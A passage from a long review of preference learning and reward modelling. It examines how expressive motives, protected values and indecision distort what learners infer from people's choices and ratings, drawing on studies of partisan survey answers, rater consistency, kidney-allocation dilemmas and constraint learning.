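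The engineer's refusal would be easier to interpret if it could be compared with choices he made in secret. If he accepts tobacco work when nobody can find out, he was probably protecting his reputation when he refused. If he still refuses, other people's opinions cannot be his whole reason. The same comparison could show whether a voter behaves differently in a secret ballot and in a show of hands.

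Even when a choice is secret, the person making it still observes himself, so an engineer who wants to think well of himself has as much reason to refuse in private as one who follows a rule or cares about smokers' lungs. To separate these motives, an observer would have to change what the engineer can infer about himself from refusing, as researchers did when they told Swiss voters that good-hearted people are good to animals. A preference learner may also become part of the audience. A voter who knows that her assistant is studying her choices might vote partly to make an impression on it, and the assistant cannot record how she behaves when unobserved.

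A stated reason can carry information that no choice does. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues that a utility function records what a person values but not why. His example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination because she does not want flu. A learner that represents this reason can predict what she will think of other ways to avoid flu, including ones she has never encountered. He proposes that learners represent how a person's values depend on one another, and infer some values from others as well as from behaviour.

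This works well when a person does one thing for the sake of another. With an expressive act, the same reasoning could produce the $600 million mistake, because inferring "she wants the tax to pass" from "she voted for the tax" looks just like inferring "she wants to avoid flu" from "she got vaccinated". A learner would need to allow for acts that people value in themselves, and asking people is the most direct way to identify those acts.

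People's answers are evidence, but they are also behaviour, so the theorem applies to speech as much as to votes. Treating an answer as sincere and well informed is a normative assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's judgements of their own values change with the order of the questions, and that some people changed their minds about Allais's gambles after hearing an argument for the other side.

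A learner can still test a stated reason against choices it has not yet seen. If the engineer refuses tobacco jobs because he sees himself as a protector of public health, he should also turn down a job at a firm that sells e-cigarettes to teenagers. If he accepts, his stated reason may have been false, or he may not think e-cigarettes do much harm, so the learner will have to ask him again.

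## What a rater's comparison does and does not record

Reward modelling collects people's judgements instead of inferring their motives from conduct. The learner treats a rater's pick as a measurement of how much she values each response. Suppose she picks the response with a question about the engineer's conscience over the one with a salary comparison. She may think it is better advice, or she may be taking a stand against tobacco, but the learner receives the same data either way.

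### A choice with no consequences for the rater

A rater seldom has to live with her choice. She isn't considering the tobacco job herself, and she won't act on either response. Her choice also has little influence on the finished model, because it is one of many thousands. Much like a voter in a large election, she can support a principle while sacrificing almost nothing.

The switching rule for voters could also apply to the rater. Suppose that if she were considering the job herself, the salary comparison would be worth $50 more to her than the question about conscience, but picking the question about conscience gives her 10 cents' worth of satisfaction. If her pick had a chance p of deciding which advice she received, she would pick the question about conscience only when p × $50 was less than 10 cents, so p would have to be below 0.2%. In a rating task p is zero, so she picks it, and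 the learner gives the higher reward to the response she would find less useful.

This argument relies on an analogy between rating and voting, which differ in several ways. A rater is paid, follows instructions, and may worry about losing work if she answers carelessly. Many comparisons depend on accuracy or clarity, which give her little to express. Each comparison also shifts the reward model slightly, whereas a single vote usually has no effect on the outcome but occasionally decides it.

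Research on expressive behaviour suggests that a rater working alone could have an expressive motive. *Expressive behavior in economics and politics* defines expressive behaviour as acts and declarations that confirm a person's identity, which could include an answer on a screen. In the experiment in *On the Demand for Expressing Emotions* (2014), people paid for the chance to express themselves after a game about money had ended, when their words could no longer affect the result. In *The Expressive Value of Answering Survey Questions*, Graham and Huber (2022) let people choose whether to answer extra questions and found that most got some expressive benefit from answering. The benefit was greatest for questions easily linked to party politics, and it seemed to come more from within than from a wish to be heard.

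There is also evidence that people adjust their answers when a machine will learn from them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Treiman and colleagues in which people sometimes overrode their own judgements to teach a system norms they wanted it to have. This suggests that a rater's answer can reflect more than which option she likes. But these people were trying to change the system, so they resemble the voter who wants the tax to pass more than the voter who enjoys supporting it.

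### Partisan answers in surveys

Political surveys also let people express themselves without consequences. Researchers call it "expressive responding" when people give answers that are more partisan than what they believe. A common test is to pay some respondents for accuracy. If the gap between Democrats and Republicans is smaller among them, some of the original gap may have been expressive.

After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, Republicans became more optimistic about the economy than Democrats, reversing the earlier pattern. The political scientist Matthew Graham tested whether people believed the views they expressed, in an experiment published in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* and described by Dolan. In April and May 2025, more than 2,800 American adults predicted official figures for growth, unemployment and inflation that had not yet been published, so nobody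 could look up the answers. Graham offered some of them, chosen at random, $2 for a correct prediction.

Without the bonus, Republicans' predictions were more positive than Democrats' by 0.44 standard deviations. With the bonus, the gap was 0.38, which was not a statistically significant change. People who could win the bonus took longer and looked up more information, so they evidently cared about it, but they wrote down much the same reasons as everyone else. Graham concluded that the partisan gap was mostly genuine.

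In *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, Rholes and Wabitsch (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about inflation. They surveyed about 1,000 people in September 2024 and a similar number in March 2025. Among people offered no reward for accuracy, Democrats' average forecast of inflation rose from 1.7% to 11.6% after the change of president, while Republicans' fell from 6.0% to −2.1%. Offering up to $10 for an accurate forecast reduced the gap between the parties by about 70%.

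Both experiments recruited people through the survey platform Prolific, and their 2025 surveys were only weeks apart, so recruitment and timing probably don't explain the difference. The larger reward might explain it, and so might the choice of question, because Graham's respondents gave less stable answers about inflation than about growth. Payment can also make people think harder, so a smaller gap does not prove that the unpaid answers were insincere. Rholes and Wabitsch describe their paper as preliminary.

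Other tests have found little expressive responding. Graham and Yair (2022), in *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, examined the claim that fraud decided the 2020 election. They encouraged people to be honest, let them express related feelings separately, and offered them bets on predictions that followed from the claim. Nearly everyone who endorsed the claim seemed to believe it, though only about half of them were confident. Garrett, Bond and Nisbet (2025), in *Self-Reported Exposure and Beliefs About Misinformation Across a U.S. Presidential Election Cycle*, invented stories critical of each side and asked people whether they had heard and believed them. People gave similar answers whichever side a story criticized, whereas people answering to support their party should have treated the two kinds of story differently.

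Most of these results suggest that partisan answers are largely sincere, although the expressive share may be large for some questions. *Seeing the Economy through Colored Glasses* (Koh, Monninger and Wang, 2026) found that households' views of the national economy were partisan, but their views of their own finances were not. Partisanship might likewise affect how a rater judges a response about national policy but not one about her own budget, even if she is honest both times.

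Researchers cannot easily run the same test on raters' values. Official figures eventually show whether an inflation forecast was right, but no such figure will settle whether the engineer should take the tobacco job, so nobody can pay a rater for the correct answer. Payment may also fail when a bet seems disloyal. Someone who expects her party to lose might refuse on principle to bet against it, and a researcher could mistake her refusal for confidence that the party will win. *The Moral Limits of Democracy and Partisanship* uses a survey experiment and data from the betting market Polymarket to separate such moral limits from biased beliefs.

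### Ratings with no preference behind them

Some answers express neither a belief nor a loyalty. In Northwestern IPR's *How does partisanship shape voters' perception of the facts*, political scientist John Bullock says "the partisan gap collapses" when people get even slight encouragement to say "I don't know". Many partisan answers may therefore come from people without a firm view who fall back on their party. A rater who must pick one of two responses cannot say that she doesn't know.

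Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should establish whether ratings are preferences at all before working out how to combine them. They distinguish four types of response, and illustrate each with a rater who scored the same text differently on different occasions:

- A non-attitude is an answer from someone with no view. One rater gave the same friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.
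- A constructed preference is a view that someone forms on the spot from whatever comes to mind. One rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.
- A measurement artifact comes from confusion or inattention. One rater gave 47 and 1 to a response that merely repeated the user's question.
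- A genuine preference reflects a real attitude, which may still be unsettled. One rater gave 63 and 85 to a response agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person.

Ghafouri and colleagues propose separating these types by checking whether a rater answers similarly when the same item comes up later, when its wording or option order changes, and when different items involve the same value. They applied some of these checks to two existing datasets.

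The first, PRISM, contains people's scores for responses from language models. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in which one rater had scored two nearly identical prompts and their responses. In 136 of them, or 20%, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. The two responses were not identical in about half of those 136 cases, so different scores could be reasonable. In 44 of the 136, the prompt, the response and the language model were all the same. They judged 25 of these 44 to be non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four artifacts and one an unsettled genuine preference.

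These proportions are weak evidence about ratings in general, because the analysis left out every case in which a rater gave similar scores. The researchers also sorted cases by whether they could imagine anyone having a real preference about the text, so greetings were almost certain to count as non-attitudes. Only four of the 44 cases concerned ethical or political questions, and none of those counted as a non-attitude. The evidence for non-attitudes is therefore weakest on the subjects where protected values and expressive motives are most likely.

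In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 raters scored how harmful requests to an AI system were. Three pairs of requests were essentially the same but worded differently, and a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for instructions on overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. In four other pairs, the researchers considered one request clearly worse, but raters scored the milder one as more harmful by over 15 points in 7.9% of cases.

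Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They also report that it moves average ratings by 13.2 points, but that figure is actually the gap between the more consistent half of raters, who gave higher harm scores, and the less consistent half. If each half supplied the same number of ratings, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only 6.6 points.

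The first figure, 18.6%, is hard to check because Ghafouri and colleagues do not explain how they got it from their counts. They repeatedly drew five raters at random and recorded the majority's verdict. Compared with draws from all raters, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. They also leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

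### How a filter can favour absolute answers

The measure that divided the raters into halves has a further problem, which matters for protected values. For each rater and each type of harm, such as harm to children, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated

inconsistency = variance of her scores for that type of harm / average variance of random sets of her scores

Each random set contains as many scores as she gave for that type of harm. A ratio near 1 means her scores for one type of harm vary about as much as her scores for unrelated requests, which the researchers interpret as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

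Suppose two raters each score five requests that involve harm to children. The first gives every request 100, so her variance is zero and she counts as perfectly consistent. The second gives 40, 60, 80, 90 and 100, because some requests are worse than others. Her variance is 464. If random sets of five of her scores have an average variance of 800, the ratio of the first variance to the second is 0.58. She counts as less consistent even if she would give the same five scores next month.

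The first rater may hold a protected value, under which every request of this type is equally unacceptable, or she may have stopped reading. Either way, a filter based on this ratio would keep her ahead of the rater who distinguished between degrees of harm. Scores near the top of the scale also have little room to vary, so the strong link between consistency and high harm scores (r = −0.65) may be partly an artifact of the measure.

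Asking raters the same question twice avoids this problem and is cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 rating budget. Developers could not screen out certain kinds of raters instead, because age, education, politics and other traits predicted almost none of the variation in the study's measure.

### One kidney and two patients

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs in each session, with up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their details reordered so that participants would be less likely to recognise the pairs.

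The larger of two studies analysed 52 people who chose between pairs of patients. The patients differed in factors such as how many years of life they would gain, how long they had waited, and how many elderly relatives depended on them. On three of the repeated pairs, almost everyone agreed, and people departed from their own usual choice 1% of the time or less. On the three pairs that divided opinion, they did so 12–14% of the time. Only five people never changed an answer to any repeated pair. When a message asked people to confirm each choice, they went back on it less than 2% of the time, which suggests that few of the changes were slips.

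To find out what predicted the reversals, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each person's choices, which estimated how highly that person scored each patient. On the pairs that divided opinion, people changed their minds more often when the two scores were close (the correlation between the score gap and the stability of the answer was 0.43). Part of this correlation comes from the method, because the scores were estimated from data that included the repeated choices, and someone who keeps switching between two patients tends to get similar estimates for both.

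Reversals also took longer than other answers. On one pair, people spent an average of 13.7 seconds when they reversed their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it, so haste probably doesn't explain the reversals. The number of details to compare did not explain much either. Four of the repeated pairs differed in all five details, and people were 99% stable on one of them and 86–88% stable on the others.

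The Bradley-Terry model predicts that people will sometimes reverse their choices on close calls. In the model, a person who picks the same patient 86% of the time behaves as if that patient's score were 1.8 higher than the other's. Her reversals are consistent with having a preference, but she might also be indifferent or find the patients impossible to compare. Leaving such pairs out would discard useful data because, as Boerstler and colleagues point out, difficult choices carry the most information about how a person weighs one consideration against another.

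A second analysis trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models trained on the same person's sessions made the same prediction for about 80% of pairs, compared with 73% for models of different people. Boerstler and colleagues also simulated people who applied a fixed list of priorities without error, and models trained on their separate sessions made the same prediction for only 89% of pairs. The difficulty of learning a person's rule from one session could therefore account for about 11 of the 20 points by which people appeared to disagree with themselves. This is a rough estimate, since real people's reasoning may be easier or harder to learn than a fixed list.

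The people in these studies had no stake in who got the kidney, and Boerstler and colleagues note that doctors or patients might answer differently. Asking the same people again cannot show whether doctors or patients would.

### Steady answers with different motives

If close calls cause reversals, a rater who follows an absolute rule should rarely reverse a choice. Someone who rejects every response that helps a tobacco firm has no trade-off to weigh. This fits the steadiness that Tanner and Medin found when they reworded the options, and that Berns and colleagues found when they asked again months later.

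An expressive answer can be just as steady. The table gives four reasons a rater might pick the response that asks about the engineer's conscience.

| Reason for her pick | Same pick next month? | Would she want this response herself? |
|---|---|---|
| She finds it more useful | Yes | Yes |
| She is taking a stand against tobacco | Yes | Not necessarily |
| She has a rule against helping tobacco firms | Yes | Probably |
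| She has no view | Often not | No preference either way |

Asking again helps identify the rater with no view, but it does not separate the other three. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, and both can be consistent while judging different things.

Ghafouri and colleagues also say that a genuine preference should predict what a person actually chooses. This test could separate the first two reasons, because a rater who is only taking a stand might choose the salary comparison when she needs advice herself. But the developer would have to observe that choice, and her comparisons of advice for other people don't show it. The steadiness of her answers may also depend on how she is asked, since Bartels and Medin found that asking differently can reverse how people with protected values respond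 to quantity.

A rater may sincerely want to endorse one response and receive the other. A stable expressive answer is therefore not an error, but it doesn't measure which response she wants to receive.

### Teaching raters to fit the model

Developers usually try to change the learner's assumptions to better match raters. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead tried to change how people answer. Their participants compared short stretches of a delivery vehicle's route in a simple computer game. In one version of the scoring, the vehicle loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin, and gets 50 points for reaching its destination.

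People can reasonably compare two routes in more than one way. Suppose the destination is seven moves away. Route A spends three moves driving away from it and collects two coins, while route B spends three moves driving towards it. If each move loses a point and each coin gains one, A has scored −1 so far and B has scored −3, which puts A ahead by 2 points. A learner built on the assumption that people compare the points scored so far, called the partial return, predicts that 88% of people will choose A.

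But A is now ten moves from the destination and B only four. If there are no more coins, A will finish with 39 points and B with 43. Regret is how far a route falls short of the best possible play. A learner that assumes people judge by regret predicts that 98% will choose B. If people judge by regret but the learner assumes they judge by partial return, it may infer that they dislike coins.

When the task involves luck, the learner also has to assume whether people judge decisions or results. A driver might take a bad gamble and happen to arrive early. Regret counts the gamble against him however it turns out, while a third measure, the change in expected return, counts his good position afterwards in his favour. Choosing a model of raters can therefore mean deciding whether they evaluate acts or outcomes, the distinction at issue with protected values.

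Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested three ways of influencing people's answers:

- They displayed each route's partial return or regret on the screen, without telling people to use it. People's choices moved towards whichever measure they saw.
- They trained people to calculate one of the measures and apply it. This also worked in the original game, with ten people in each group. In a new game with different scoring, people trained on partial return still followed it, but those trained on regret did not, possibly because the task had tired them.
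- They changed only the wording of the question. This had statistically significant effects for some measures in some versions of the game.

Preferences that conformed more closely to the intended measure did not always produce a better reward function. Showing people either regret or partial return generally helped the learner find a reward function that led to nearly optimal play. Training people helped when the measure was regret but gave comparatively poor results when it was partial return. The effect on language models may also be smaller at present, because most ratings concern a single response, and these measures differ little when there is only one step to judge.

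Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they want to change how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. This is a fair description of what happens in their game. They taught participants the scoring rules beforehand, so they knew what participants were supposed to value and could check whether the learning algorithm had recovered it. A participant who learns to calculate regret is applying the same scoring rules more carefully.

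Nobody has a scoring rule for an engineer's moral objections to a job. Suppose a developer trains raters to judge career advice only by its results for the user. A rater who used to reject every response that helped a tobacco firm now picks the one that compares salaries whenever the job would leave the user better off. Her answers fit the reward model better, but that shows only that she followed her training. The training has improved the measurement if she now thinks her earlier answers were mistaken, but if she still thinks it wrong to help the firm, it has removed one of her values from the data. To find out which happened, the developer could ask her whether she endorses her new answers and check them against choices she makes outside the task.

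Ordinary instructions to raters can have the same effect on a smaller scale. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research by Buyl and colleagues in which raters had much discretion in interpreting principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and often reached different judgements. Stricter definitions would make the raters' answers easier to compare, but those answers would reflect less of the values that led them to disagree.

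## Learning rules, separate priorities and indecision

A rater who must pick one of two responses cannot say what rule she followed, which of her concerns mattered most, or that she could not decide. Several research groups have built learning algorithms that try to recover some of this information. Much of their work uses the task Boerstler and colleagues studied, choosing between two kidney patients, because people find the choice hard and disagree about it.

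### The rules people say they use

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about this task. They asked each participant to imagine sitting on a hospital committee that writes the rules for allocating kidneys, and then talk through three choices between patients. They described the patients by the years of life they would gain, dependents, obesity, working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list and past serious crimes.

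Half of the participants used cut-offs or treated features in some other nonlinear way. For three, it mattered whether a patient had dependents, but not how many. Another compared years of life first, and looked at dependents only when the years were close. Others gave each patient a point for every advantage. When interviewers showed participants five possible strategies, many said that weighing the features was closest to what they did, but they could rank the weights only roughly.

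Almost all participants said, without being asked, that race, gender and religion should play no part. A linear model can predict their choices correctly by giving these features a weight of zero. But a zero weight would also fit someone who merely thinks that race is uninformative about transplants, so the choices do not show whether a participant would object to using race.

One participant liked the idea of a computer deciding, because then they would not have to feel guilty about the result. This is a concern about who makes the choice, like the engineer's concern about who works for the tobacco firm. A model fitted to choices between patients cannot represent this concern, because who makes the choice is not a feature of either patient.

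Interviews also have weaknesses. Four participants changed their minds about what mattered while explaining it, and people may construct a rule afterwards to justify a choice they made by feel. Keswani and colleagues also picked two of the three comparisons because people in an earlier study had often reversed their answers to them, so participants probably hesitated more than they would have over an ordinary set of comparisons.

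### Fitting a model to the rules

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, turned these accounts into a model with two stages. In the first stage, each feature of a patient passes through its own learned function, which may be a line, a curve or a step. In the second, the model adds up the results for each patient and compares the totals:

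P(A over B) = σ(Σ hᵢ(Aᵢ) − Σ hᵢ(Bᵢ))

Here Aᵢ is patient A's value on feature i, hᵢ is the learned function for that feature, and σ is an S-shaped curve such as the logistic function. The function for one feature may also depend on another feature. For one participant, extra years of life counted only if the patient had no dependents.

The model still gives each patient a single total. With a logistic σ, it is a Bradley-Terry model whose scores can be nonlinear, so it cannot represent cyclic preferences or options that a person finds incomparable. Cousins and colleagues prove that three of their basic conditions on choice guarantee a single score for each option.

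The bends are still useful for protected values. Suppose the landowner thinks that felling ten woods is no worse than felling one. A straight-line score makes felling ten woods ten times as bad, whereas a step can assign −10 to felling one or more woods. The step captures his insensitivity to quantity, but it still implies that he would consent in return for some gain worth more than 10.

To test the model, Cousins and colleagues fitted it to 70% of each person's comparisons and predicted the other 30%, and repeated this 20 times. The data came from 15 people in one study, 40 in another, and five simulated people who followed rules taken from the interviews. The table shows the average accuracy of several of the models they compared.

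| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Bradley-Terry | 90% | 78% | 77% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

In the second study, the new model beat Bradley-Terry by 12 points, but logistic regression, which the paper describes as Bradley-Terry with linear scores, came within a point of the new model. Cut-offs therefore did very little to help predict real people's choices. They helped more with the simulated people, whose rules contained cut-offs by design.

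The stronger argument for the model is that a person can understand it. One participant's fitted curves show that the first dependent mattered much more than the second, and that past crimes hardly mattered. The participant could say whether those curves were right, which nobody can do with the weights of a neural network.

### Priorities that single comparisons miss

The two-stage model keeps a person's concerns separate and then adds them together. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) question both the adding and the comparisons the model uses as input.

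They start from decision rules, each of which fixes an answer for every case that might come up, such as who gets the kidney for each possible pair of patients. A person has several priorities, such as "save the most years of life" and "treat similar patients alike". Each priority ranks whole rules from best to worst and has a weight for its importance. The learner usually receives only answers about single cases, so the person has to work out what each priority implies for one case without knowing the rule's answers in the others.

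For some priorities this is impossible. Suppose a charity has two identical grants to award, Ann and Ben are the candidates for each, and a donor wants the grants shared equally. She wants the first grant to go to Ann if the second goes to Ben, and to Ben if the second goes to Ann. These two possibilities cancel out, so her wish for equality has no effect on her answer when she is asked about either grant on its own.

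Now suppose Ann is the donor's cousin, and the donor puts 90% of the weight on equal sharing and 10% on helping family. The donor's answers reflect only the second priority, so she picks Ann both times. A learner that assumes each case can be judged on its own will award Ann both grants. If perfect equality and complete favouritism each score 1 on their own priority, that rule is worth 0.10 to the donor, while sharing is worth 0.95. Asking more questions of the same kind will not help, because, as Flanigan and Si prove, the weight on a priority that cancels out in every case cannot be learned from such comparisons.

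Other priorities affect the donor's choices in a misleading way. Suppose there are two grants, and the donor's only priority is that Ann should get 55% of them and Ben 45%. She judges outcomes by their squared distance from those shares. If the second grant goes to Ben, giving the first to Ann rather than Ben reduces that distance by 0.6. If the second goes to Ann, giving the first to Ben rather than Ann reduces it by 0.4. A donor who averages the two possibilities therefore leans towards Ann for the first grant, and likewise for the second. The learner then gives Ann both grants, although the donor wanted a nearly even split.

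Identity-driven motives can have the same structure. The engineer may want a career with no tobacco work at all, which depends on all his choices together. If he expects ten offers, the other nine could turn out in 512 ways, and refusing this one preserves a clean record in only one of them. Averaged over all 512, the motive almost vanishes. But he probably assumes that he will refuse the others too, and then it counts in full. Flanigan and Si leave open how people fill in the missing cases, which greatly affects how much a motive like this one counts.

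### Letting people say they cannot decide

The model also allows conflicts between priorities to go unresolved. It keeps the total weighted support for each of the two options, not just the difference between them. The person is indifferent if both totals are small, and in conflict if they are large and nearly equal.

Suppose the engineer's concern for public health counts 0.50 in favour of refusing a job, and the salary counts 0.45 in favour of accepting it. He then compares two other jobs that differ only in that one has a slightly shorter commute, which counts 0.05 in its favour. The difference is 0.05 both times, so a Bradley-Terry model predicts the same near-even split. Flanigan and Si's model classes the first choice as conflict and the second as indifference.

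Flanigan and Si simulated people who had to choose between patients even when they were indifferent or in conflict. The 
patients were described by five features, and the simulations used 40 different sets of weights. The learner assumed that every answer followed the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, but the simulated people departed from it whenever they were indifferent or in conflict. Some tossed a coin, some followed their most important priority, and some chose the patient most like themselves. The errors in the learned weights were 14–24% of the largest possible error.

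| How people settled hard cases | Average loss from the learned rule | Loss in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Tossed a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Followed the top priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| Chose the patient most like them | 2.6% | 39% |

Each loss is a share of the gap between the best and worst available choices. Average losses are small because most cases are easy. The third group had something like an identity-driven motive to favour their own kind, but only in hard cases. This motive caused the largest losses because the learner modelled it as a view about which patients deserve a kidney.

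The alternative is to let people answer that they are undecided. In another simulation, the learner treated these answers as evidence about people's weights. At a moderate level of indecision, its error fell below 0.05, on a scale that runs to 2, after about 25 questions. A learner that forced a choice still had an error of 0.16 after 100 questions, even though the people answering behaved exactly as it assumed. A learner that discarded the undecided answers did worse still, with an error of 0.34.

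An undecided answer is informative because it puts both an upper and a lower limit on each priority's weight. Suppose two priorities favor opposite options equally strongly before weighting, and a person is undecided unless one priority has at least 70% of the weight. Without noise, a forced choice reveals only which priority has more than half the weight. An undecided answer shows that both weights are between 30% and 70%, and a firm answer shows that one is at least 70%.

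Asking people to distinguish conflict from indifference barely changed the speed of learning. The distinction could still matter for what the learner does next, because choosing at random is a poor way to decide for someone who cares greatly about both options.

These savings come from simulated people who report their indecision accurately. Real people might choose "undecided" to avoid effort, as Flanigan and Si acknowledge. They might also hide their indecision about a taboo trade-off, since Tetlock and colleagues found that people disapprove of hesitation in such cases. The simulations also used only priorities that can be judged case by case, so they do not show that an undecided option would recover the donor's wish for equality.

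Flanigan and Si model a taboo, or protected value, as a weighted priority like any other. A large but finite weight on the landowner's forest can imitate a strict refusal, but a payment could still outweigh a small enough risk to the forest. A designer could instead write the refusal into the part of the model that turns priorities into answers. Flanigan and Si point out that this choice isn't neutral, because it treats the refusal as a habit of answering rather than a commitment.

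### Machines that rarely hesitate

The language models of 2024 and early 2025 were a poor substitute for people here. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) compared human answers to kidney dilemmas with those of models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Across 14 dilemmas, 17.3% of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% for the models they tabulated. That comparison is a little unfair because it sets many people against repeated answers from one model. But when participants could choose to toss a coin, individual people did so much more often than any of the models. Replacing the coin with "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference.

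Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller models on 30 answers from each of 132 people and tested them on ten more answers from each. With the coin toss allowed, the best model's accuracy rose from 45% to 66%, about the same as a simple neural network trained on those answers alone. The models learned to toss coins, but more than 60% of their tosses came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases in which the person was undecided. Some of these errors were unavoidable because people hesitate over different things, and the prompts described the patients but not who was answering.

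### Learning what a person will not do

None of these methods treats a refusal as a limit. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning does. The learner starts with a reward function for what the person is trying to achieve, together with a record of his behaviour, and infers which acts he rules out. In outline:

1. Find the behaviour that earns the most reward within the limits inferred so far. At first there are none.
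2. Compare it with what the person did.
3. Where the learner's solution profits from an act that the person avoids, mark that act as more likely to be forbidden.
4. Repeat until the two match.

Suppose the engineer wants a high salary, and the learner's model of him includes this. The learner predicts that he will take the $90,000 tobacco job. When he takes a $70,000 job instead, it marks tobacco work as forbidden. If the tobacco firm had offered only $60,000, the learner could not have inferred anything from his refusal.

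The method depends on starting with the right reward function. If the tobacco firm is also two hours from his home and the reward function omits commuting, the learner will classify his dislike of driving as a principle. Researchers have mostly tested such methods on simulated robots and vehicles, where they know the reward and set the limit themselves.

No number of refused offers can show that someone has a true limit rather than a large penalty for crossing it. Suppose a landowner has refused 100 offers worth 10 units each. If selling is forbidden, the chance of 100 refusals is 100%. If selling carries a penalty of 20 units, and he chooses with the usual Boltzmann noise, the chance is 99.5%, so the refusals barely help to distinguish the two explanations. Refusing a single offer worth 30 would be strong evidence against a penalty of 20, under which that refusal has a probability of about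 1 in 22,000. But with a penalty of 40, that refusal is almost certain. Each larger offer he refuses only raises the lowest plausible penalty.

Limits on risk are easier to tell from penalties if the stakes change. The landowner who accepts an average risk of one in a million tosses a coin over whether to build a road that is worth 10 units and carries twice that risk. He would also be content to toss a coin if, instead of a limit, he applied a penalty of 5 units for each one-in-a-million risk, because the road would then be worth nothing to him. If the road were worth 20 units, he would still toss the coin under the limit, but under the penalty he would always build, because the road would come out 10 units ahead.

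Constraint learning suits protected values of the form "I must not do this", including those that apply only to the holder's own acts. It suits duties less well. The landowner whose rule is "protect forests" has to clear a firebreak, and a list of forbidden acts can express this duty only by forbidding everything else he might do. Forbidding every alternative could also reproduce the expressive voter's yes vote, but it would wrongly have her vote yes even on a committee where her vote was likely to cost her $1,000.

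### Learning what a value means

To weigh integrity against income, a learner needs a way to score options on integrity. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues split the task in two. First, people who know the field compare options on one named value at a time, and the learner fits a separate reward function to each value. Then the learner infers from a particular person's choices how much weight she gives each value.

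Their example is a driver who cares about efficiency and sustainability. A route through the city scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, and a motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. The driver gives efficiency twice the weight, so the city route totals −5.6 and the motorway −5.4. She takes the motorway, which is slower but saves enough fuel to make up for the lost time. An observer who assumed that people always follow their most important value would wrongly conclude that she cares more about sustainability than efficiency.

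The method also rules out protected values, because its totals are weighted sums, in which enough of one value always makes up for a loss of another. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues state that ethical imperatives play no part in their model. Expressive motives fit better, because each value's reward can attach to an act as well as to a situation. "Standing up for the poor" could be a value that a yes vote promotes whether or not the tax passes, and "the poor have more money" could be a second value. Identity is harder to capture, because the method assumes that everyone has roughly the same understanding of each value. People may agree on what makes a road trip efficient, but two engineers can both want to live up to their profession and disagree about what that involves.

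*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to groups. The learner sorts people into clusters and fits one set of weights to each. Every simulated person compares pairs of action sequences once for each value and once overall. This helps the learner distinguish someone who cares little about safety from someone who has an unusual idea of what is safe.

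The tests used 15 simulated firefighters with five sets of weights and 28 simulated drivers with 14 sets. The new method correctly predicted 96.8% of the firefighters' overall preferences and 90.8% of the drivers', compared with 92.2% and 89.0% for an earlier algorithm. One of the firefighters' two values was saving lives at all costs, but the model still represents it as a weight, so a large enough gain on the other value could outweigh it. The simulated people's preferences were also weighted sums by construction, so these results cannot show whether real people's preferences are.

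### Keeping the reasons in words

Flanigan and Si propose another way to find the dimensions, which is to ask the person. The learner would ask her how the rule should behave, turn her answer into formal priorities, and use comparisons only to estimate their weights. When she gave an answer it had not predicted, it could ask why and add a priority. A donor who said "share the grants equally" would have told the learner the one thing her comparisons could never reveal. Nobody has yet tested the proposal, and Flanigan and Si recognise that the learner could mistranslate what a person says, since even "save the most people" has several reasonable formal versions.

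*Reflective Verbal Reward Design* (2025) uses two language models. The first talks with a person about examples of an agent's behaviour and prompts her to reflect on what she likes and dislikes. The second judges new behaviour on her behalf, directly from that conversation. In studies with 30 participants, this method was 9–12% more accurate than a similar one without the reflective conversation.

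A reward model of this kind can represent any motive that a person can put into words, including "I would never sell, and please don't ask", but it may not apply the motive correctly. Dickerson and colleagues found that showing language models a few of a person's past choices did not recover that person's preferences about kidneys. Providing the person's reasons may work better than providing choices alone, and newer models may do better than those they tested. But a model that rarely gives an undecided answer could also turn a person's mixed feelings into a firm verdict.

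### An offer unlike any in the data

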